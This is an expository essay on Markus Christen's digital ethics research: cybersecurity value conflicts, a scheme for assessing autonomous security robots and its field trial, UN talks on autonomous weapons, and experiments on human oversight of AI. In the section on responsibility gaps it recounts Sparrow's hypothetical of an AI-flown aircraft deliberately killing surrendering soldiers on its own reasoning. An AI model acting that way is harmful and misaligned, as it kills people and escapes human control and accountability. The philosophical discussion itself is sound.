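# Markus Christen's work on digital ethics at the University of Zurich

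## Who is Markus Christen, and what does his work say about the ethics of cybersecurity?

Markus Christen is a Swiss ethicist at the University of Zurich. He is managing director of the university's Digital Society Initiative (DSI), leads its Digital Ethics Lab and has a post at the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine. He works on the ethics of cybersecurity, on robots used for security and on human control of AI systems.

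Christen came to ethics through the sciences. According to the University of Zurich's *Markus Christen* page, he studied philosophy with physics, mathematics and biology in Bern, worked for five years as a project manager and science journalist, and then took a doctorate in neuroinformatics at ETH Zurich with a thesis on patterns of nerve impulses. He then held research posts in ethics at Zurich and in moral psychology at the University of Notre Dame. In 2015 he completed a habilitation in biomedical ethics, the qualification beyond the doctorate that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of a professor. He lists empirical ethics first among his interests. This field uses surveys, experiments and interviews alongside philosophical argument, and Christen develops measures of moral competence and moral reasoning for it.

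The Digital Society Initiative (DSI) is the university's centre for research, teaching and public debate on digital change, and all seven faculties support it. According to the DSI's *History & Impact* page, a working group of professors planned the centre, which opened in September 2016. Its overview for the tenth anniversary year, *The DSI in 2026* (2026), reports more than 1,400 researchers. The DSI's *Digital Ethics Lab* page lists armasuisse Science and Technology, the technology centre of the Swiss defence ministry, as a funder. Armasuisse paid for much of Christen's work on autonomous systems, which are machines that carry out at least some of their functions without human intervention. The scheme he helped to write for assessing such machines excludes systems that consist only of software. His work on cybersecurity addresses the moral problems of software.

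### The 2020 volume

Most of that work comes together in the open-access book *The Ethics of Cybersecurity* (Christen, Gordijn and Loi, 2020), which has eighteen chapters by philosophers, lawyers, computer scientists and people who defend networks for a living. Bert Gordijn directs the Institute of Ethics at Dublin City University, and Michele Loi was a philosopher in Christen's lab. The book grew out of a project called CANVAS ("Constructing an Alliance for Value-driven Cybersecurity"). The European Commission funded the project, and the Digital Society Initiative dates it to 2017–2019. CANVAS brought technology developers together with ethicists, legal scholars and social scientists, and concentrated on business and finance, health, and law enforcement with national security. It published four white papers, on ethics, law, public attitudes and technology, and the editors built the book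 on them. The book's first part explains the technical, moral and legal foundations, the second discusses problems such as hacking and cyberwar, and the third gives recommendations to practitioners.

The editors start from the dilemma that too much emphasis on security can damage equality, fairness, freedom or privacy, while too little undermines people's trust in the digital systems they depend on. Some of the hardest cases hardly involve privacy. Christen and colleagues give the example of a government's computer emergency response team, the unit that handles attacks on networks. It can stop a ransomware campaign (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key) by shutting down the servers that collect the payments. This protects future victims by ruining the attackers' business, but current victims, whose files are already encrypted, will never get them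 back.

Christen, Gordijn and colleagues had done the preliminary work in a 2017 article that combined a quantitative analysis of the literature with case studies. Their diagram of the field shows cybersecurity helping to prevent physical and informational harm. It also shows security doing damage through monitoring and surveillance, and through the effort and money it requires.

### Values and how they conflict

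Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft and a co-author of the 2017 article, wrote the chapter that argues for the book's central claim in full. He takes values to be varieties of goodness that give people reasons to act, and sorts those at stake in cybersecurity into four clusters. The security cluster covers reasons to protect people and other valuable things from harm. The privacy cluster also includes autonomy, dignity and anonymity, and gives reasons against collecting or sharing personal data without consent. Fairness includes equality, non-discrimination and democracy, and matters because attacks and defences affect people unequally. Accountability differs from the other three in being a procedural requirement that people explain and answer for decisions that may harm others. Van de Poel also adds values specific to each field, such as health in medicine.

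His definition of a value conflict has three conditions. Someone must choose between at least two options for which at least two values matter; different values must favor different options; and no value may trump the others, meaning that any small amount of it outweighs any large amount of the rest. Many apparent conflicts don't meet these conditions when examined in detail. Monitoring all cable traffic does sacrifice privacy for security, and complete anonymity does the reverse, since attackers can use it to hide. But targeted monitoring can protect privacy by catching an intruder before personal data leak, and keeping users' details confidential improves security by denying fraudsters the information they use to tailor messages to victims. Privacy in a computer system also requires some cybersecurity.

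Some philosophers have tried to resolve conflicts between security and privacy by ranking the two values. Kenneth Himma put security first, because people need some of it to stay alive and enjoy anything else. Adam Moore defended privacy and accountability against the usual arguments for giving them up. Van de Poel finds both positions too general, and this seems right, since even Himma concedes that a tiny gain in security cannot justify just any loss of privacy. Van de Poel would rather ask which data a security measure needs, who may see them and how long they are kept. A better design often serves both values, and he holds that people facing a conflict have a duty to look for one.

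The same approach helps with other pairs of values. A company or ministry that publishes its defences to be accountable also informs attackers, so van de Poel suggests closed forums, such as a parliamentary committee bound to confidentiality. Security and fairness conflict when an intelligence service finds a flaw and keeps it secret for its own use, because citizens and firms then face a risk they don't know about. His chapter gives no rule for conflicts that redesign cannot remove, and he relies on judgement in context to settle them.

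### Ways of reasoning about a case

In their chapter "Ethical Frameworks for Cybersecurity", Loi and Christen discuss how to make ethical judgments about cybersecurity. They begin by arguing that security is good only to the extent that it protects something good by decent means. It is therefore not a moral value in its own right, and "more security" is never a complete answer to an ethical question.

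Two frameworks already guide practice. One, principlism, applies a short list of principles. Its standard text in this field is the Menlo Report of 2012, which the US Department of Homeland Security issued for research on information technology. Loi and Christen discuss three of its principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and limiting harm) and justice. They interpret each as what W. D. Ross called a *prima facie* duty, one that binds unless it conflicts with a weightier duty. They object that the list leaves practitioners to do the hard part, which is weighing the principles against each other.

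Loi and Christen borrow a human rights approach from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt for assessing whether a measure infringes privacy, data protection, non-discrimination, due process or free speech. They add physical integrity, because attackers can now reach medical devices. Under Hildebrandt's test, drawn from the European Convention on Human Rights, a justified infringement must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society. She also separates two meanings of "balance": a trade-off, in which a right is limited at its edges while its core stays intact, and checks and balances, in which every new security power comes with a new safeguard. Necessity here means that the infringement is proportionate to the danger, which nobody can judge without estimating how likely the danger is. Principlists also need such estimates to weigh benefits against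 harms.

So both frameworks lead into the ethics of risk, and here the chapter is at its most exact. Loi and Christen imagine ransomware on 1,000 computers in a hospital. A software company has a 65 per cent chance of producing a decryption tool within a month. Under policy A, the response team isolates the machines and shuts down the payment servers, whereupon the malware corrupts the data. Each computer has a one in 1,000 chance of holding data whose loss kills a patient, so the probability of at least one death is

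1 − (999/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

Under policy B, the team waits. If the tool doesn't arrive, the infection spreads to a million more computers and costs society €400 million, mostly in payments of about €500 each.

A utilitarian compares expected totals. Loi and Christen put the expected loss under B at €260 million, but they use 65 per cent as the probability of failure. In the case they describe, that probability is 35 per cent, so the expected loss is €140 million. The error does not affect their objection. As long as a life has some finite value, €500 losses to enough people will outweigh it, and many find that unacceptable.

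Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, has the same problem, since it too may require comparing one death with a huge sum. It also ignores probability, so anyone who followed it could not cross the street to buy an ice cream and would reject every security measure with some remote chance of disaster.

A strict believer in duties or rights holds that if killing an innocent person is wrong, so is any act that has any chance of killing one. This standard permits few acts. One can relax it by setting a threshold, say 5 per cent, which forbids policy A when the risk is 63 per cent and permits it when the risk is minute. Loi and Christen object that no one has shown why the threshold should be 5 per cent, or what it should be for lesser harms. They also draw on theories of justice to argue that a single threshold for everybody seems unfair, because losing €500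 may expose a poor household to further dangers that a wealthy one never faces.

Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, do not add up losses across people. They compare the strongest complaint that any one person could make against each option. A complaint against dying is stronger than a complaint against paying €500, so they conclude that the team should wait. Contractualists disagree about cases where nobody knows who will be harmed. On the *ex post* view, the complaint belongs to whoever in fact dies. On the *ex ante* view, each person's complaint is weaker the less likely the harm is to happen to them, and a 63 per cent chance that someone dies may be only a small risk to each patient in a large hospital.

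Loi and Christen lean towards the *ex ante* view but show a problem with it. Suppose a defender can build only one of three tools against a piece of malware. The first saves every computer but deletes all text and spreadsheet files. The second saves everything except the data on Apple machines, which are a tenth of the total. The third also loses all the data on a tenth of the machines, but they are picked by a digit that the malware has assigned and nobody can read beforehand. The *ex ante* contractualist rejects the second tool, because Apple owners know they will lose everything, yet accepts the third, because every owner would rather take a 10 per cent risk of losing everything than certainly lose their documents. Both tools ruin the same number of machines, and whether the victims can be identified in advance seems a poor reason to treat the tools differently. Loi and Christen conclude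 that in hard cases like this the most plausible contractualism gives the same answer as utilitarianism.

Their last framework is contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy means information flows as people expect from the norms of a setting. For example, what a patient tells a doctor should not reach an employer. Loi and Christen extend the theory from information to all the settled expectations of a practice. An assessor establishes the context, lists the information and dealings that a security measure affects, works out which norms it changes, and flags the measure if it changes any. The assessor then identifies the goals and rights at stake and asks whether the change serves or harms them. Nissenbaum's theory favours the status quo only as a starting point, so a flagged measure may still pass. This framework is the most usable part of the chapter, though it is more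 useful for finding problems than for settling them, because the final step again requires weighing goals against rights.

The book also contains a rival treatment of ransomware by Morgan and Gordijn, who ask whom a company owes care and consider its shareholders, employees, customers and others in turn. They conclude that a company under attack should look for a decryption key and, if it can't find one, bargain with the attackers. In one investigation, three out of four attackers gave discounts. That advice is hard to reconcile with the work of the editors' emergency team, which tries to destroy the business that such payments fund.

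### A pacemaker with a lock

The health care chapter, by Karsten Weber and Nadine Kleine, offers a test case. Doctors can read and adjust many pacemakers and insulin pumps by radio. An attacker could in principle do the same, as security researchers have repeatedly demonstrated, and in 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced that nearly half a million pacemakers needed a software update. Encryption and passwords would keep intruders out, but they might also lock out an emergency doctor who has to reprogram an unconscious patient's device in a hospital that lacks the key. The editors add that encryption drains the battery, and that a flat battery means another operation.

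Weber and Kleine analyse the case using the four principles of biomedical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. A lock serves autonomy, because patients decide who reads their data, and it prevents the harm an attacker might do. But in an emergency it hinders the doctor's duty to do good. Usability is a matter of justice, because a device that patients must manage themselves favours those who are good with technology. In a related article in *Cybersecurity in health*, Loi, Christen and colleagues (2019) concluded that this tension between autonomy and justice remains even for someone who ranks autonomy above all else. Weber and Kleine think there is no general ranking of the principles, and ask designers to publish their reasons so that others can question and revise them.

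They apply only principlism to the device, but the other frameworks can be applied to it without much difficulty. On a rights view, physical integrity is a reason both to restrict access to the device and to allow it, so ranking rights won't help. Hildebrandt's second sense of balance is more useful, since it supports giving emergency staff access and recording every use of it.

For a utilitarian the sum is simpler than in the ransomware case, because everything on both sides is a risk of death. Let *a* be the chance that the lock prevents a fatal attack, *e* the chance that it fatally delays a doctor, and *s* the added risk from battery operations. Looking at deaths alone, the lock is right if

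*a* > *e* + *s*.

When Weber and Kleine wrote, they knew of no real attack on an implant. They thought a targeted attack improbable because the attacker might have to stand close by and would need a motive to kill. That keeps *a* small for most patients. They give no figure for *e*, so the calculation can't be completed, though what is known weighs against a lock with no override.

Maximin gives no guidance for a single patient, because the worst outcome is death either way. Absolute duties forbid both designs, because each carries some risk of killing. A threshold gives an answer only after someone has chosen it. The *ex ante* contractualist agrees with the utilitarian only when patients face similar risks. Dick Cheney had reason to fear assassination as US vice-president, so his doctors switched off the wireless function of his pacemaker, but a patient who collapses twice a year has reason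 to object to losing that function. This difference is a reason to let doctors adjust the settings for each patient.

Under contextual integrity, the lock is immediately suspect. People expect an emergency doctor to treat an unconscious patient without asking permission, and the lock changes that, so its designers have to justify it. Several of the frameworks thus support a lock with an emergency override, the kind of redesign van de Poel recommends. How strong to make the lock depends on two probabilities that nobody in the book supplies, which supports Loi and Christen's point that estimates of risk are unavoidable.

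### What later writers did with the book

Later authors mostly used the volume as an overview of the field. Formosa and colleagues (2021) cited it and proposed their own principlist framework, which adds explicability to the four biomedical principles. Explicability requires that people be able to understand a security technology and know who is responsible for it, which covers much of what van de Poel includes under accountability.

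For *Practical Cybersecurity Ethics*, Flechais and Chalhoub (2023) drew on van de Poel's clusters and on Loi and Christen's survey of frameworks. They interviewed fifteen security experts, guided by the Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, a standard outline that divides the discipline into 21 areas. They chose Formosa's ethical framework because it was the first to deal explicitly with AI. They found that research on cybersecurity ethics had grown, but little of it had reached professional practice, and that existing codes of conduct were too broad to help with particular dilemmas. This is an uncomfortable finding for the editors of the 2020 book Christen co-edited, who had hoped to equip practitioners. The interviews do support the book's main theme, however. Experts in every area said they had to make security decisions that mix technical facts with subjective judgement, and the problems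 differed between areas.

In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, published the same year, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) gave a simpler version of the medical implant case. They imagined researchers who discover a flaw in a wireless implant whose maker has gone out of business. No one can repair the flaw, and by stipulation no one will ever exploit it. If the researchers publish, frightened patients may have a beneficial device removed; if they keep quiet, they deny patients information about their own bodies. Reasoning from consequences favours silence, while reasoning from rights favours disclosure. Kohno and colleagues don't choose between them. They want to help reviewers at security conferences, who often disagree about whether a paper is ethical without noticing that they are reasoning from different theories. Setting the chance of an attack at zero makes that conflict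 easy to see, but it also removes the uncertainty about attackers that Loi and Christen consider central to the ethics of cybersecurity.

AI is the largest gap in the 2020 volume, as its editors acknowledged, although one chapter touches on AI in critical infrastructure. In the introduction, Christen and colleagues predicted that AI would make both defence and attack more efficient, and that attackers would corrupt the data that AI systems such as self-driving cars depend on. They proposed leaving autonomous decision-making and machine learning to another book. By 2023, the experts whom Flechais and Chalhoub interviewed were worried about the growing use of AI in their work, and the two researchers called further study of its ethics urgent.

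## How does the scheme for assessing autonomous security robots work, and what happened when it was used?

Three years before the cybersecurity volume, Christen led an Armasuisse-funded project on robots for armies, police forces and rescue services. It aimed to help public bodies identify the ethical problems that come with such a robot before buying it. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2017) sets out a method in three steps.

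Christen was the principal investigator, and Raphael Salvi was his research assistant. Thomas Burri of the University of St. Gallen focused on the law, and Joseph Chapa, a major in the philosophy department of the US Air Force Academy, focused on the security sector. Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio of Delft and John Sullins of Sonoma State University, worked on the ethics. The team searched the literature, interviewed 21 outside experts and held a two-day workshop in Zurich, which Swiss officials and the International Committee of the Red Cross attended. The participants gave feedback but were not asked to endorse the result.

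The white paper is meant to help the Swiss authorities avoid systems that are ethically dubious and politically risky, or at least avoid paying for long assessments of them. It is also meant to contribute to the international debate on autonomous weapons, especially the United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

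### The three steps

In step 1 the assessor decides whether the machine falls within the scheme at all. It must be able, at least in a rudimentary way, to sense its surroundings, compute, act physically on the world and communicate. If it lacks any of these capacities, it is out. The assessor then rates five dimensions of autonomy as low, medium or high:

- autarchy, or how well the machine copes without an outside supply of energy
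- independence from human control
- interaction with its environment
- learning
- mobility

On learning, for example, a machine rates low if it only follows its program. It rates medium if it learns but people suspend its training to test it before use. It rates high if it explores on its own and learns in ways that people can explain only with great effort.

The scheme covers any machine that is high on at least one of the five dimensions and excludes those that are low on all five. Assessors judge intermediate cases individually, and Christen and colleagues advise applying the scheme when in doubt. They exclude landmines, for example, because exploding when somebody comes near is a simple automated response, and the decision that matters is the soldier's choice of where to lay the mine. They add that a weapon outside the scheme can still be a serious ethical problem, as mines are.

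In step 2, the assessor considers whether the robot is meant to harm people or destroy objects, answering four questions with "yes", "no" or "unclear". The questions are whether the robot carries a weapon such as a gun or explosives, or could easily be fitted with one; whether it can damage people's senses or nerves, for example with a blinding laser; whether its designers intended it to terrify people; and whether it has some other destructive device, such as a microwave emitter. A guard robot that may use force on an intruder who ignores several warnings counts as built to harm, even though its main purpose is to protect a building. If the army passes a robot on to the police, the whole assessment starts again, because the likely uses have changed.

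The white paper is inconsistent about how to treat an "unclear" answer. In the main text, a robot is exempt from the additional criteria for harmful systems only if it gets four clear "no" answers. In the summary table, a robot with an "unclear" and no "yes" gets a case-by-case decision. The difference matters to anyone buying a borderline robot, because the additional criteria concern killing.

Step 3 is the assessment proper. Every robot faces 29 criteria, and a robot built to harm faces eight more.

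| Group of criteria | All robots | Extra if built to harm | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical features | 2 | 1 | Do safeguards keep people away from moving parts? |
| Behaviour | 11 | 3 | Can investigators reconstruct an accident from recorded data? |
| Interaction with the operator | 7 | 1 | Can the operator regain control when the robot errs? |
| Conditions of deployment | 4 | 2 | Could robots working together behave in unexpected ways? |
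| Other | 5 | 1 | Does the robot resist hacking? |

Several of these criteria support meaningful human control, which requires that people keep enough control over a system to be morally responsible for what it does. Another criterion, meant to prevent responsibility gaps, is whether authorities can work out afterwards who was responsible for a failure.

The assessor gives each criterion a colour. Green means the robot meets the criterion reliably enough according to the best test now available, so a better test may later change the rating. Amber means there is considerable doubt, or too much uncertainty to give a credible rating. Red means the robot fails the criterion, and grey means the criterion doesn't apply and is left out of the assessment. The assessor also gives each criterion a low, medium or high weight, depending on how much it matters for that robot.

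The criterion on dilemmas is an example. A rescue robot may have to choose which of two collapsed buildings to search first. It gets green if it can to some degree foresee such situations and warn its operators, and if the choices it makes alone are ones a trained rescuer would make. It gets amber if it stops, because the victims in both buildings may then die. It gets red if its choices are unpredictable or systematically depart from what a professional would do. The criterion is given more weight the more often dilemmas are likely to arise and the more depends on them.

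Some of the colour descriptions are less well thought out. Under the criterion on lethality, a weapon that both its maker and its user intend for killing gets amber if tests show that unintended deaths are extremely unlikely. The same weapon without adequate tests matches none of the four descriptions, because the red for poor testing covers only systems that both parties intend to be non-lethal. An assessor would presumably fall back on the general definition of red. The criterion on public opinion has a worse fault, which is that a government can avoid a red by keeping its weapon secret. A weapon gets red if public debate has proved divisive, but grey if no debate has taken place. This fault matters less because Christen and colleagues treat the criterion as supplementary.

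### Why there is no pass mark

The more red and amber ratings a robot gets, the stronger the justification needed to deploy it. Providing that justification is not part of the scheme, and Christen and colleagues do not set a number of red ratings at which a robot fails. One reason is that the norms behind the criteria are abstract, and some criteria are much harder to apply than others. For example, it is harder to establish how a robot that learns will behave in a place where nobody has tested it than to check whether a rotor has a guard. The list of criteria is also open, since new technology may require additions, and the buyer has to balance ethics against money, law and technical performance.

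This is sensible up to a point, since a threshold of, say, five reds would have been as arbitrary as the 5 per cent risk threshold that Loi and Christen later objected to in their ransomware case. But it means that the scheme can't stop a purchase, though it can embarrass the buyer. There is no rule for combining colours with weights, so nobody can tell whether one high-weight red is worse than three low-weight ones, and a buyer who has already settled on a robot need only write a justification.

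Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges every state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal review must reach a clear answer. Christen and colleagues want their scheme to supplement such reviews. Anyone using the scheme to assess an armed robot also needs a legal review, because it is part of the evidence for the criterion on targeting.

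The two procedures also differ in scope. Article 36 covers weapons and methods of warfare, so it doesn't require a review of an unarmed rescue robot. A lawful weapon can still get a poor rating under the scheme. A robot designed for combat on land gets a red rating for its theatre of war, because civilians are likely to be nearby and telling them from fighters is extremely difficult to automate. The undersea and air domains get a green rating.

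### The trial on four prototypes

In July 2020 Burri and Daniel Trusilo, also of the University of St. Gallen, tried the scheme on four prototypes during an exercise at a training site for search and rescue teams. They watched the machines at work and then interviewed the leader of each development team, using the scheme's core questions as a guide (Trusilo and Burri 2021, *The Ethical Assessment of Autonomous Systems in Practice*).

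The four machines had little in common. ANYmal is a four-legged robot that searches underground spaces. Mobula is a fixed-wing drone that intercepts other drones with a net gun. Armano is a 13-tonne excavator that digs trenches and builds walls by itself, and RAD Copter is a small helicopter drone that looks for radioactive material inside buildings. All four had the required capacities and rated high on at least one dimension of autonomy, so the scheme applied to them. Only Mobula counted as built to harm and was assessed against all 37 criteria.

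Trusilo and Burri discuss ANYmal in most detail because it is the most advanced of the four. It can explore unknown terrain for about an hour without human input before it must return to a charging station. It can adapt its behaviour from experience in training, but it doesn't learn during a mission. By the white paper's definitions, this suggests high ratings for mobility and independence from human control, and a medium one for learning. Autarchy is harder to rate. ANYmal depends on a charger that people have to provide, which suggests a low rating, but it returns to the charger by itself, which could justify a medium one. Two careful assessors might disagree about this, even though it is among the simpler judgements in the scheme.

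ANYmal's ratings for military use depended heavily on how the criteria were worded. For dual use, meaning the risk that someone converts a civilian robot to military purposes, it got amber with medium weight. Its developers had not considered this risk, but they also had not made it easy to attach weapons to the robot. A design that did so would have been rated red. For misuse prevention, ANYmal got red, again with medium weight, because nothing in its design would stop an army from using it to search a tunnel for enemy fighters instead of disaster victims, and Trusilo and Burri thought such unwanted uses likely.

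Whether that would be misuse is debatable. ANYmal belonged to CERBERUS, a team of walking and flying robots that went on to win the $2 million first prize in the Subterranean Challenge in September 2021. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, organised the competition to find faster ways to search underground spaces in combat as well as in disasters. By that description, searching for enemy fighters is one of the intended uses. The assessors took disaster relief to be the robot's purpose and got a red rating. Someone who assessed the same robot using DARPA's description might not have.

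None of the four teams had given priority to appearance or cybersecurity, and they said they would deal with both later. ANYmal's wireless link was unencrypted and open to hacking, because its developers considered an attack during a competition unlikely. They hadn't thought about how the robot looked either. Appearance hardly matters in a competition, but it matters a good deal to someone trapped in near-darkness under rubble who has never seen a robot before. Trusilo and Burri ask whether such a person would feel relief or fear. They also point out that appearance and cybersecurity may be harder to fix once the rest of the design is finished.

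### What the trial revealed about the scheme

The distinction in step 2 worked poorly. All four machines could hurt people if misused, and Trusilo and Burri suggest that it may be better to apply every criterion to every robot. This is reasonable, since a 13-tonne excavator that digs without a driver is hardly less dangerous to bystanders than a drone that fires nets at other drones. But some criteria would have to be rewritten first. Several of the additional ones, including those on lethality and on limits in time and space, are marked grey for any robot not intended to cause harm, so the excavator would get no rating on them. Step 2 also misses robots that contribute to violence without committing it. If ANYmal found enemy fighters whom soldiers then killed, the answer to all four questions could still be "no".

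It is also hard to define where a robot ends. The scheme leaves out pure software, yet a robot's software may run on a computer somewhere else. The scheme also transfers poorly to groups of linked systems, and ANYmal was part of a group of robots that merged their data to make maps. One criterion covers unexpected behaviour among linked robots, and Trusilo and Burri flagged ANYmal under it, but it is only one of 29, and ANYmal's links to other robots may be the most important fact about it. A robot's parts can also change. Someone could fit a human-controlled weapon to an autonomous drone, which would transform the ethics of the whole machine without changing its autonomous parts.

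It is also hard to decide when to make an ethical assessment. A government must review a weapon before using it and again after modifying it, but no rule sets a time for an ethical assessment. A prototype is poorly suited to a final verdict because its developers will keep changing it, but at that stage they can still act on criticism. Trusilo and Burri found that the developers knew little about policy on autonomous systems, were not well placed to judge the military potential of their own machines, and relied on governments and international bodies to set limits. They conclude that the main benefit may come from discussing the criteria with engineers, though nobody can measure it. They don't report that any team changed its design afterwards.

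The greatest obstacle was access, because developers of advanced security systems are reluctant to discuss them with outsiders. Trusilo and Burri spent much time and effort getting permission. This difficulty limits what the trial can show about the cases armasuisse wanted help with. Three of the four machines were unarmed and the fourth fired nets, so nobody tested the criteria for lethality and targeting on a weapon meant to kill people.

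The trial was also not independent. Burri had helped to write the scheme, and armasuisse also paid for part of the trial. The authors declare no conflict of interest and report that the funders had no role in the study. Much of the evidence came from the team leaders, who had an interest in how their machines were rated. More importantly, the trial did not measure whether different assessors would reach the same ratings, so a red rating for ANYmal may reflect the assessors as much as the robot. Two groups could easily test this by rating the same robot separately and counting how often their colours match.

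Trusilo and Burri plan to improve the scheme by revising its weights to take better account of how likely a harm is. This would bring it closer to the standard risk tables that engineers and armed forces use, which rate risks by both the severity and the probability of harm.

### Swiss policy and the United Nations talks

Burri and Christen returned to the subject in *Legal and Ethical Dimensions of Robotics in the Security Sector* (2022), an expert report in German on recent developments in security robotics. Its seven recommendations deal, among other things, with the role of ethics while international humanitarian law on autonomous weapons remains in stalemate. *Eight Recommendations for Ethical and Legal Assessments of Robotic Systems* (Burri, Christen and colleagues, 2024) covers robots that interact with people.

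It is unclear whether any Swiss authority has used the 2017 scheme to decide on a purchase. The authorities do know Christen's work. The page *Controlling autonomous systems in the security sector*, from the Digital Society Initiative, describes a workshop at which he presented two survey studies to about 30 people from the armed forces, armasuisse, the federal administration and research. But funding and attendance are not evidence that any authority used the scheme, and the 2020 trial was a research exercise on prototypes that their developers had brought.

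The international debate has moved slowly. The parties to the CCW set up a group of government experts in 2016, and in 2019 the group affirmed eleven guiding principles, which Trusilo and Burri considered a good start that nobody had managed to put into practice. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026, but they did not. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a week-long conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations.

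Løvold (2026) describes the last night of the talks in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and he clearly favours one. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By two in the morning, the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions, but it no longer specified whether the result would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, nevertheless called the outcome a significant achievement.

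The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding text in 2028 as well. In the meantime, states remain bound by existing humanitarian law, including Article 36.

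## Can people stay in control of AI systems, and whom do they blame when one does harm?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft, flown by an AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the killing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, but Sparrow argued that when a machine does it there may be nobody to charge. The programmer and the commander cannot fully control a system that learns from experience, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. In his view the aircraft cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He concluded that armies must not use such weapons, since a just war requires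 that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine does harm and nobody can justly be held responsible. Kneer and Christen (2024) explain in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* that the argument for such gaps rests on the old principle that people are culpable only for what they can control. For example, a driver whose wheel comes off is blameless if she has had the car checked and could not have foreseen the fault.

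Meaningful human control is the usual proposal for keeping somebody responsible. Wood (2026), a philosopher in Hamburg, traces the phrase to Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36. In 2013 the group called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. In 2018 Santoni de Sio, who had helped write Christen's evaluation scheme, and Jeroen van den Hoven found that policymakers and designers still had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Having a person present is not enough, since an operator may press the button without understanding the machine or the situation.

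Christen and his colleagues treated much of this as something to test by experiment. Armasuisse funded one of their projects, on people who must make ethical decisions quickly and under uncertainty, such as soldiers, police officers and rescuers. According to the Digital Society Initiative's *Evaluation of digital support in ethical decision making*, Christen ran the project with Thomas Burri and the computer scientist Abraham Bernstein, and it combined experiments with ethical and legal analysis.

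### Can people tell when a machine is about to fail?

A supervisor can prevent a mistake only if they see it coming. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, including Christen, tested this in *Human control redressed* (2023) with a video game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it between two flags. In June 2022, 119 students in Zurich played thirty practice rounds. About one landing in ten succeeded, and most players never managed one.

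The students then watched between half and three-quarters of each of forty recorded landings and guessed how each would end. An AI had flown twenty of the landings and a human operator the other twenty. A correct guess could earn them eight francs. The researchers had picked recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often, but they flew differently. People tended to steady the craft in the middle of the screen and then come down, while the AI flew outside the flags and slid along the ground into place. Only some of the students knew whether they were watching the AI or a human.

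| Correct guesses | AI pilot | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successful landings, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failed landings, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Overall, the students guessed correctly about 58 per cent of the time for the AI and 67 per cent for the human. Six in ten of the recorded landings succeeded, so a student who always guessed "success" would have scored 60 per cent, slightly better than the students did for the AI. However, the students got no feedback from which they could have learned that rate.

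The students also didn't notice the difference. When asked how many guesses they had got right, they gave nearly the same number for both pilots. Students who landed better in the game didn't predict any better, but they thought they did. This suggests that putting experts in charge may not solve the problem.

Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to the AI's style of flying, since knowing who was flying made no difference. An AI trained to fly as people do might therefore be as easy to predict as a person. The task also differs from real supervision because failures were common and missing one was no worse than a false alarm. A supervisor usually watches for rare faults in a system that mostly works. That system may well outperform a person, which would at least partly make up for its being harder to predict.

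### Trusting an expert that nobody holds responsible

In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) studied how people treat advice from an AI when lives depend on it. They recruited 428 participants online to act as drone operators in a simulation built with professional game designers. Some chose where to bring down a terrorist's drone before its bomb reached a football stadium, while others chose where to deliver gas masks after an explosion at a chemical factory. In a typical rescue decision, participants chose between an 83 per cent chance of saving 34 people, a 51 per cent chance of saving 87, and a 48 per cent chance of saving 92. The first option is the most likely to save anyone, but it saves only about 28 people on average, compared with about 44 for each of the others.

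Participants made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI, and had thirty seconds for each. Half of the advice favoured the surest option and half the one with the highest average, and neither expert gave clearly bad advice. Some participants were "in the loop", meaning that they made the decision after the expert advised them. The rest were "on the loop", meaning that the expert decided and they could veto.

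People thought the AI more capable than the human expert (5.66 against 5.15 on the trust scale) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 against 5.00). On average, 121 people marked each moral item, such as sincerity, as not fitting the AI instead of rating it, while 45 did so for the human. They still relied on the AI. In the first two decisions they overruled both experts about equally often, but in the third and fourth they overruled the AI less often (39 and 38 per cent of the time, against 46 and 43 per cent for the human).

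Participants rated the human expert's moral responsibility at 4.39 out of 7 and the AI's at 2.64. They rated the AI's programmer at 3.69 and its seller at 3.81, which Tolmeijer and colleagues interpret as a shift of responsibility to the people behind the machine. That may be right, but the researchers didn't ask about the people who had trained or employed the human expert, so we can't compare those figures with the human case. Participants held themselves equally responsible in both cases.

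Whether people were in the loop or on the loop made almost no difference to trust, reliance or responsibility, although this distinction is central to much of the debate about control. The researchers point out that they had reminded all participants, in both set-ups, of their final responsibility.

These experiments are now technologically outdated. The lunar pilot was a small neural network that had learned a single game, and the AI drone expert was prearranged advice labeled as coming from an AI. The participants also answered before ChatGPT came out, and people who have since worked with AI every day may trust it differently.

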